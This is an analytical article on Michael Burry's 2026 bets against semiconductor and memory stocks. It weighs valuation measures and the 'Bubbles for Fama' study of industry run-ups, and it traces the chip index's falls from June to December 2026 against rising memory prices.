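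This is a strong argument against expecting a fall as deep as the one after 2000, but a weaker one against expecting any crash at all. If forecast profits stayed the same and the chip index's multiple dropped from 27 to 17, the index would fall 37 percent, slightly more than Burry's puts required on 8 May.

Chip companies were also growing fast when the dot-com bubble burst. Chip stocks peaked in March 2000, early in what became a record year for sales. Worldwide chip sales rose 37 percent in 2000 and fell 32 percent in 2001, according to World Semiconductor Trade Statistics. Gartner's forecast of 64 percent growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the shares were safe.

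Burry gave two reasons for doubting that the profits would last. One concerned Nvidia. In *The Heretic’s Guide to AI’s Stars Part III*, published on 22 May, he accepted that demand was strong but argued that a few buyers accounted for most of it, and that a temporary phase of training and testing models was distorting their orders. He compared this to the bullwhip effect, in which swings in demand grow as they pass up a supply chain. If AI use rises 10 percent, a cloud company that expects further growth may order 20 percent more servers, and the server maker may order 30 percent more chips to be safe. When use stops growing, the chipmaker's orders fall the most.

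Earlier in May, Burry had forecast that Nvidia's gross margin would shrink by 15 percentage points over four years and that its growth would fall to almost nothing. A drop from 71 to 56 percent would cut gross profit on each dollar of sales by about a fifth. The end of growth would probably lower the share price more, because few investors would still pay 19 times profit for a company that had stopped growing.

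The claim that training distorts demand is the weakest part of this argument. By the spring of 2026, cloud companies were already shifting their purchases towards inference, which serves paying users. The concentration of buyers is a more serious problem, since four companies planned to spend a combined $710 billion or so.

His other reason concerned memory, which he called "the most reliable cyclical sector in all of technology". Analysts at JPMorgan had suggested long-term agreements had ended the cycle. Burry thought such confidence was typical of a market top. He argued that multi-year contracts "are the feature that will become the bug", because manufacturers with guaranteed sales feel safe to build and keep building after the shortage has turned into a glut.

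Micron's behaviour fits the first half of this pattern. It raised its planned investment from $20 billion to $27 billion in the same six months that it signed most of its agreements. But most of the new factories could not produce much until mid-2027 at the earliest, so a glut was unlikely before Burry's puts expired. His bet could still pay off before a glut arrived, because Micron's shares had fallen well before its profits in both 2018 and 2022.

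### How expensive the whole market was

Burry also cited figures for the wider market. The best known is the Shiller CAPE, which divides the level of the S&P 500 by the companies' average annual profit over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. It was 40.1 on 8 May, compared with a record of about 44 in December 1999.

Averaging profits over ten years keeps one unusually good or bad year from distorting the result, but it makes a market with fast-growing profits look expensive. If an index stands at 4,000 and its average profit over ten years is 100, the CAPE is 40. If profit in the latest year is 160, the ordinary multiple is 25. Which is the better guide depends on whether profits stay near 160 or fall back, which is also the question about Micron.

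The Miami Herald notes that when the CAPE has exceeded 35, returns over the next ten years have tended to be zero or negative after inflation. But the ratio had never been that high before the late 1990s, and ten years have not yet passed since it next rose above 35, in 2021. All the completed ten-year periods therefore start in or around the dot-com bubble, so they are not independent evidence that 2026 would turn out like 2000.

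The Nasdaq-100 reached a record price of 6.73 times its companies' annual sales on 5 May, according to Burry, even though the software companies that usually have the highest ratios were out of favour. This was above the level of 2000. The ratio depends on profitability as well as price:

price ÷ sales = (price ÷ profit) × (profit ÷ sales)

A price of 6.73 times sales is 67 times profit at a 10 percent profit margin, but 27 times profit at a 25 percent margin. Companies such as Nvidia and Micron keep far more of each dollar of sales as profit than most technology companies did in 2000, so part of the record ratio reflects higher margins. Burry expected those margins to shrink, which is a good reason to compare prices with sales rather than profit.

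### What followed earlier industry run-ups

The best evidence on how often steep rises end in a crash comes from *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017). The Nobel laureate economist Eugene Fama had argued that nobody can identify a bubble in advance, because stocks that have risen a lot do not go on to earn unusually low returns on average. *Bubbles for Fama* tested this claim on American stocks in 48 industries, using prices from 1926 to 2014.

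"Bubbles for Fama" counts a run-up when an industry's stocks return at least 100 percent over two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. The industry must also have gained at least 50 percent over five years, to exclude recoveries from a slump. The paper defines a crash as a fall of 40 percent or more from any point in the two years after the industry first meets these criteria.

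Only 40 run-ups qualified, and 21 of them crashed. The chance of a crash in an ordinary two-year period was 14 percent. The authors then varied the size of the required gain, and repeated the exercise for industries outside the United States since 1985:

| Two-year gain required, both in total and above the market | American run-ups | Share that crashed | Share that crashed, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
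| 50% | 168 | 20% | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 67% |

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. After the 40 American run-ups, the industries' stocks returned an average of 7 percent over the next year and zero over two years, about the same as the market. The 19 industries that did not crash gained an average of 46 percent over two years, which offset the others' losses.

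Timing was the other difficulty. On average, the industries that crashed peaked six months after they first met the test, rising another 30 percent in that time. Nine of the 21 peaked within three months, while computer hardware took 17 months and more than doubled before peaking.

Chip companies belong to the study's electronic equipment industry, which met the test in December 1999. In the episode Burry had in mind, the industry's stocks rose another 31 percent to a peak three months later and then fell 75 percent. The study's list also includes 1978, when health care stocks had more than doubled. They kept rising by more than 65 percent a year for the next three years.

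### Whether the 2026 rally met the test

The S&P 500 gained about 43 percent over the two years to 8 May 2026, from a starting level near 5,190. To beat it by 100 percentage points, the chip index had to gain 143 percent, so it had to start below about 4,850. It was trading at roughly 4,800 in early May 2024, so it narrowly met the test on the day of Burry's warning.

The match is inexact because Greenwood and colleagues used month-end figures, included dividends, and weighted companies by full market value, whereas the chip index caps its largest members. Nvidia would have counted for far more under their method. But the chip index was well above the 75 percent threshold and well below the 125 percent one, so small differences in method are unlikely to move it across either.

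The closest historical estimate is about a 50 percent chance of a crash by May 2028, three to four times the normal risk. That figure is less precise than it sounds, because the study has far fewer than 40 independent cases. Its 21 American crashes fall into only eight periods, and five of the crashes happened around 2000. Greenwood and colleagues also say that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt".

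They also looked for features that distinguished the run-ups that crashed from those that did not. One was acceleration, the two-year return minus the first year's return, which is high when most of the gain is recent. It averaged 1.23 for run-ups that crashed and 0.91 for the rest. The chip index gained 148 percent in the year to 24 April 2026. Its acceleration was 1.48 if it was flat the year before, or 1.33 if it had lost 10 percent, both above the average for run-ups that crashed.

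The market's cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) averaged 25 before run-ups that crashed and 19 before those that didn't. In May 2026 it was 40, which also points to a crash. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the gap suggests, because the CAPE has been much higher since the 1990s than it was in most of the earlier cases.

Other signs were more reassuring. In run-ups that crashed, newly listed companies had usually risen more than older ones. Apart from Sandisk, whose business was much older than its listing, the leaders in 2026 were companies such as Intel, Micron and AMD, which had been listed for decades. Companies in industries that later crashed had also tended to sell many new shares while prices were high. Intel's sale of a stake to the government fits that pattern, but Sandisk was spending billions to buy back its shares. Sharp increases in volatility were another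 warning sign. Daily swings were large in March and April, but the study measures each industry's volatility relative to that of all other stocks, which were swinging too.

Sales growth did not help predict which run-ups would crash, because companies were growing fast in nearly all of them. This matters for the argument from profits, since a booming business had not protected earlier investors. But sales are not profits, and probably few industries in the study had profits that grew as fast as the memory makers'.

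The study's figures were less favourable to Burry's puts than to his warning. As of 8 May, SOXX had to fall 36 percent in about eight months for the puts to be worth anything at expiry. Only 8 of the 40 American industries were down that much a year after they met the test. A bet with a one-in-five chance or less can still be good if it pays enough, and puts with strike prices far below the market price are often cheap. But Burry could easily be right about a crash and still lose what he paid for the puts.

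His advice to own fewer stocks of every kind has more support. In the two years after an industry run-up, the American stock market returned nothing on average, 10 percentage points less than government bills. When the run-up ended in a crash, the market lost 13 percent. Greenwood and his co-authors found that investors who sold a booming industry's stocks at the right signals did better by moving into government bills than into other stocks.

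## The falls of June to December, while memory prices still rose

Chip stocks kept rising for six weeks after Burry's warning. The chip index rose from about 11,775 on 8 May, the day of the warning, to a record close of 14,634.72 on 22 June, according to *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026). By 4 December it was 36 percent below that record and 20 percent below its 8 May level.

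| Close | Chip index | Compared with 8 May |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 14,634.72 | +24% |
| 13 November | 10,146.32 | −14% |
| 20 November | 8,408.59 | −29% |
| 27 November | 9,186.71 | −22% |
| 2 December | 9,626.80 | −18% |
| 3 December | 10,002.29 | −15% |
| 4 December | 9,362.48 | −20% |

The index was still up 32 percent for the year on 4 December. The S&P 500 closed that day at 7,297.07, only 1 percent below its 8 May level, so the fall since May was mostly confined to chips and other AI stocks.

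On 20 November the chip index closed 43 percent below its record, exceeding the 40 percent fall that Greenwood and colleagues call a crash. This fall would probably not count as a crash in their data, because they use month-end prices and the loss had shrunk to 37 percent a week later.

Memory prices and memory makers' profits kept rising during these months. If the spring rally had depended only on reported profits, chip stocks should have held their gains.

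### Large swings in June

The index was already unstable when it reached its record. Bloomberg reported in its end-of-quarter review, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, that the index lost more than 10 percent on one day in June and gained 7.9 percent on another. By June 29, it had moved less than 1 percent on only one day that month. In the last full week of June, it fell 7.9 percent, its worst week since April 2025.

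Bloomberg attributed that week's fall to doubts about how long demand would last. CJ Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, said the biggest concern was whether the cloud companies would keep increasing their investment after 2026. None of the four largest cloud companies had cut its spending plans. But Apple had raised its prices because memory cost so much, and OpenAI was reportedly thinking of delaying its stock market listing.

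The two largest companies in the index had begun to fall well before its peak. Nvidia's gain for the year shrank from 15 percent on 8 May to 4.5 percent at the end of June, and Broadcom's from 24 percent to 7.6 percent. Between those dates, Nvidia's shares fell about 9 percent and Broadcom's 13 percent, while the index gained 17 percent. The later part of the rally depended on fewer companies, such as Micron and Intel.

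SK Hynix was also trying to raise $29.4 billion by listing shares in the United States. Large share sales at high prices were one of the warning signs in Greenwood and colleagues' study. The planned sale was nearly five times the $6 billion of buybacks Sandisk had announced in April.

### The falls of the autumn

| Date | Chip index | Main news |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October, late morning | more than −7% | Intel's shares fell 28% |
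| 5 November | −12.25% | Fear of new limits on building data centres |
| 20 November | −10.73% | Nvidia's shares plunged amid doubts about AI investment |
| 24 November | −7.88% | Investors reversed most of the previous day's jump |
| 4 December | −6.40% | OpenAI missed its revenue target, and Nvidia delayed a filing |

Intel could account for only part of the fall on 30 October. Even at the 12 percent cap for the largest member, its 28 percent drop would have taken 3.4 percentage points off the index. Sandisk was also down 11 percent, AMD almost 10 and Micron 5, according to EconoTimes' *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%* (2026). Other chip stocks had also moved with Intel on 24 April, when its good results lifted nearly all of them.

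On 5 November, the index had its second-worst day since records began in 1994. Investors were wondering whether US officials elected two days earlier would restrict data-centre construction, according to an Agence France-Presse report in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026). International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026) reported double-digit losses for chipmakers, equipment suppliers and chip funds.

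Such restrictions would hurt chip companies even if demand for AI kept growing. A cloud company that can't get permission to build a data center has nowhere to put new servers, so it delays ordering them.

Two weeks later, the index fell 17 percent the week Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier. Nvidia forecast about $130 billion for the following quarter, EconoTimes reported. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned that month after reports about his personal conduct, and the company reinstated him on 23 November. Chip stocks soared that day and lost most of the gain the next. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) found only two comparable reversals in three decades.

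On 4 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and almost 20 percent below its internal target. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, had met a lukewarm reception, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (梁, 2026). This mattered to chip investors because it raised doubts about whether OpenAI could afford the hundreds of billions of dollars it had promised to spend with Microsoft, Amazon and others.

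Nvidia also delayed its quarterly report to the securities regulator that day. It said it had found a material weakness in its financial controls and that senior managers had not disclosed relationships as its rules required. Its shares fell almost 8 percent, but Nvidia made up at most 12 percent of the index, so its fall would have lowered the index by at most about one percentage point. AMD fell 8 percent, Intel more than 7 and Micron more than 4.

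Shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, rose more than 4 percent to a record on the same day. Some of OpenAI's missing revenue may have gone to Anthropic, and if so, total demand for computing would have weakened less than the fall in chip stocks implied. But the two companies had made separate commitments to their suppliers, and Anthropic's success would not help OpenAI pay what it owed.

### Memory prices kept rising, but much more slowly

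TrendForce's figures for contract prices show a sharp slowdown at almost exactly the time the index peaked.

| 2026 | Conventional DRAM | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | +93–98% | +85–90% |
| April–June | +58–63% | +70–75% |
| July–September | +13–18% | +10–15% |
| October–December | +10–15% | +15–20%, later cut to +8–13% |

All but the first DRAM figure are forecasts. DRAM prices roughly tripled in the first half of the year, and the later forecasts imply a further rise of a quarter to a third in the second half.

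TrendForce published its third-quarter forecast on 3 July, 11 days after the index's record. Long-term agreements were one reason for the smaller increases, along with the strain on PC and phone makers. Several American cloud companies had signed contracts that limited price rises, so suppliers had to get most of their increases from other customers, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026).

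According to the same July report, American cloud companies had been stockpiling DRAM because they lacked the CPUs to finish their servers, and they kept buying because they expected a shortage in 2027. Some of the demand in the spring and summer was therefore for memory that would not be used for a while.

Memory makers still earned record profits despite the slowdown. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was just under $200 billion, up 369 percent from a year earlier, while the volume shipped grew only about 4 percent, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. If the 4 percent also covers a full year, the average price was about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier. Samsung made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, or roughly $80 billion.

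Revenue was also about 29 percent higher than TrendForce's total for the second quarter, so prices had probably risen somewhat faster than TrendForce forecast in July. Barclays found that prices rose 20 percent for DDR5 and 24 percent for the older DDR4 over three months. These were good results, but nothing in the autumn matched TrendForce's large upward revisions early in the year.

Buyers outside data centres were cutting back. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported that shipments of phones and PCs fell about 20 percent and that PC brands were putting smaller SSDs in their mainstream models.

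### What forecasters expected for 2027 and 2028

Flash was the first kind of memory that TrendForce expected to get cheaper. In late November it forecast that flash contract prices would fall by up to 5 percent in the first quarter of 2027 and that the decline would spread to every type of flash from the second quarter, according to 권 (2026), *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*.

Chinese cloud companies caused much of this change. From the middle of the fourth quarter they reduced their orders of enterprise SSDs for 2027, because they could not get enough GPUs, already had large inventories and were slow to earn money from AI. North American companies ordered more, but not enough to make up the difference. PC makers, also holding large inventories, had begun to reduce their own orders months earlier.

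Flash supply was also growing. TrendForce expected the industry to invest 26.7 percent more in 2027 and to produce 25–30 percent more bits. The Chinese company YMTC was among the producers expanding. It shipped 14 percent of the world's flash in the second quarter of 2026, third behind Samsung with 25 percent and SK Hynix with 22 percent, according to Counterpoint figures cited in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026). TrendForce noticed that YMTC had become more flexible in price negotiations. A producer that wants more market share has a reason to offer discounts, and if it does, American and Korean manufacturers can't easily keep prices up.

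TrendForce still expected flash revenue to grow 29 percent in 2027, to $419.3 billion. That is about the same as the growth in output, so the average price would hardly change from 2026. But prices rose throughout 2026 and ended the year well above its average, so an unchanged average in 2027 implies a considerable fall from the December level.

DRAM was in a stronger position. Chinese companies also cut their orders for server DRAM, but North American buyers quickly took the supply they gave up. TrendForce forecast that DRAM revenue would grow 69 percent in 2027 to $1.15 trillion. In its main scenario, contract prices would rise by less each quarter, level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, as 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reported.

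In July, TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to rise every quarter until the end of 2027, and on 6 November it thought price increases would speed up in early 2027. But by 27 November it was reporting that buyers were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 because American policy might slow data-centre building and Nvidia might change how it finances smaller cloud companies.

The manufacturers disagreed. Samsung expected the shortage to last until 2028. SK Hynix said that agreements signed or under negotiation would take up nearly all its DRAM and HBM output until 2029. Both companies benefit when customers believe memory will remain scarce, and contracts still under negotiation don't commit anyone to buy.

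Spot prices had only just begun to fall. On 27 November a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33 for immediate delivery, 0.7 percent less than at the previous reading. The contract price for the same chip had been $48 in September, up from $8.70 in October 2025. Because the spot price was still a quarter higher than the September contract price, manufacturers could still raise contract prices even as spot prices fell.

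### Why shares fell while profits rose

A share price equals forecast profit per share times the multiple investors pay for it, so lower multiples explain the whole fall unless analysts had cut their profit forecasts. At the end of June, the chip index stood near 13,740, about 26 times forecast profit. If the forecasts had not changed by 4 December, the multiple would have been just under 18, below its ten-year average of 19. If analysts had raised their forecasts, as the growth at Nvidia and the memory makers suggests, the multiple was even lower.

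Micron shows the beginning of this change. Its shares cost $1,048.51 just before its June results and $1,065.08 on 29 September, the day before its next results. Over those three months, the forecast for its next quarter's profit rose 13 percent, from the company's $31.00 a share to analysts' $34.95, according to *Michael Burry Swapped Shorts for Micron Puts* (Ehsan, 2026). Investors were therefore paying about 10 percent less for each dollar of forecast profit.

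Micron's growth was also slowing. Analysts expected its profit per share, which had doubled in the May quarter, to grow 25 percent in the August quarter and 11 percent in the following quarter. Investors who had bought in the spring because every forecast turned out too low had less reason to hold the shares in the autumn, even though profits were at a record high.

A share price depends on profits for many years ahead, so it can fall while current profit rises. Suppose an investor who requires a return of 10 percent a year expects a company to earn $100 a year for three years and $73 a year after that. The company is worth about $797 to this investor. If the investor then expects $120 next year but only $55 a year afterwards, the value falls 24 percent, to about $609, even though next year's expected profit has risen 20 percent.

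This is probably the main explanation for the fall between June and December. The news on the worst days was mostly about whether customers would build and pay for data centres in 2027 and later, and very little of it was about current sales. By 13 November the index had already fallen 31 percent from its record, nearly two weeks before TrendForce lowered its revenue forecasts for 2027. Micron's shares also began falling in 2018 and 2022 while its profits were still growing.

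The order of events is weaker evidence than it looks, because TrendForce was partly reacting to the same news as investors. Worries about American policy appear both in its November forecast and in the accounts of 5 November. Some memory buyers may also have become more cautious because they saw chip stocks falling.

Higher interest rates could also have lowered multiples. The ten-year US Treasury yield was about 5 percent on 4 December, and traders had been betting that the Federal Reserve would raise rates. But rates affect all shares, and the S&P 500 was almost back at its May level. On 4 December, a weak jobs report pushed yields down, according to 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 AI芯片股领跌美股市场* (2026), but chip stocks still fell.

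Forced selling probably deepened the losses on the worst days. On 5 November the chip index was down about 8 percent in the late morning and about 12 percent by the close. Leveraged funds, which had to buy as prices rose in April, now had to sell as prices fell, and they usually trade near the end of the day. By the same formula, a triple-leveraged fund that started 5 November with $10 billion would have had to sell $7.35 billion of exposure by the close.

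The quick rebounds support the same conclusion. From 20 November to 3 December the index gained 19 percent, although nobody had announced anything that would raise the chip industry's future profits by that much. Muse had blamed the swings in June partly on "a newness to the investor base", and Goldman Sachs had reported then that hedge funds were selling while retail investors moved in and out. If many of the remaining owners had bought recently because prices were rising, they had little reason to keep their shares when prices fell.

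But forced selling explains the size of one-day falls better than it explains a loss that lasted five months. Funds that have to sell eventually finish selling, and bargain hunters can then push prices back up. In December the index was still 36 percent below its record, so many investors who were free to buy must have thought chip stocks were worth much less than they had thought in June.

### Burry's trades and the $330 puts

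On 13 August, Burry wrote that his short positions had roughly broken even so far but were "tipping into a loss position". According to *Michael Burry Ramped Up His Bets Against Micron and the QQQ ETF* (Moadel, 2026), he had increased his bet against Micron as the shares approached $1,000. He had also replaced his puts on a Nasdaq-100 fund with new ones at a higher strike that expired in June 2027, which allowed more time for the fund to fall. He also closed his short position in Tesla at a profit and raised his cash to 12 percent of the portfolio.

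Six weeks later, Burry expected the fall to come sooner. He wrote on 28 September that he had replaced all his short positions with puts because he was "moving timelines up" and wanted more leverage. Unlike short positions, puts expire. His new Micron puts had a strike price of about $500 and expired in June, so they would be worth something at expiry only if the shares fell by more than half. He bought more puts on SOXX at the same time.

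In October Burry moved most of his bets against single companies into puts on the Nasdaq-100 and chip funds, according to The Korea Daily's *Michael Burry* (2026). When technology stocks recovered around 12 November, he called the recovery a "bull trap" and doubled his puts. The chip index fell 17 percent the following week.

On 20 November Burry sold half his puts on Nvidia and half his puts on SMH, the other large chip fund, according to 东方财富网's *大空头”Michael Burry表示：卖掉了一半持有的英伟达看跌期权以及一半VANECK半导体ETF看跌期权* (2026). By the 24th he had sold the rest of the SMH puts and three quarters of the Nvidia puts, and had bought options that would gain if Nvidia rose, according to 金融界's *大空头”Burry最新持仓* (2026). On the 25th he sold his last Nasdaq-100 puts and said he was betting almost entirely on rising prices, apart from puts on Palantir and one other company. He called this temporary and planned to bet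 against Nvidia again if its shares neared $200.

Up to 4 December these sales looked well timed, as the chip index had risen 11 percent since its close on 20 November and the Nasdaq-100 had risen 7 percent since the 24th. He had been much less consistent about when the boom would end, pushing the date back in August and bringing it forward in September. By late November he had closed nearly all the bets that depended on that timing.

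By early December, SOXX had not fallen to the strike price of the January 2027 puts that Burry bought in April and May. It closed at $137.60 on 4 December. That price almost certainly reflects a three-for-one share split, since the fund had cost about $460 on 24 April and the chip index had since fallen only 11 percent. Options exchanges adjust contracts for splits, which would turn the original $330 strike into $110.

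On that basis the fund was still 25 percent above the strike and had to fall another 20 percent to reach it by the January expiry. A calculation using the chip index gives nearly the same result. A Benzinga report carried by Webull put the strike about 27 percent below SOXX's close on 27 April, which corresponds to an index level of about 7,600. Even on 20 November the index closed more than 10 percent above that level.

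Burry may still have made money on the puts by selling them early. A put's price depends on the chance of a further fall as well as on the fund's current price, and in November investors were paying a lot for protection. On November 20, one investor spent $93 million on 20,000 SMH puts with a strike about 8 percent below the market price, according to EconoTimes' *Investor Spends $93 Million on Puts Betting Semiconductor ETF Will Fall* (2026). Each contract covers 100 shares, so the buyer paid $46.50 a share, about 11 percent of the fund's price, for protection until September 2027.

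Burry's description of his holdings on 25 November rules out a large position in SOXX puts, so he had presumably sold them by then. Whether he profited depends on when he sold. The puts would have been worth very little in June, when the fund was far above the strike price, and much more on 20 November, when the fund was about 12 percent above the strike and the puts had two months left before expiry.
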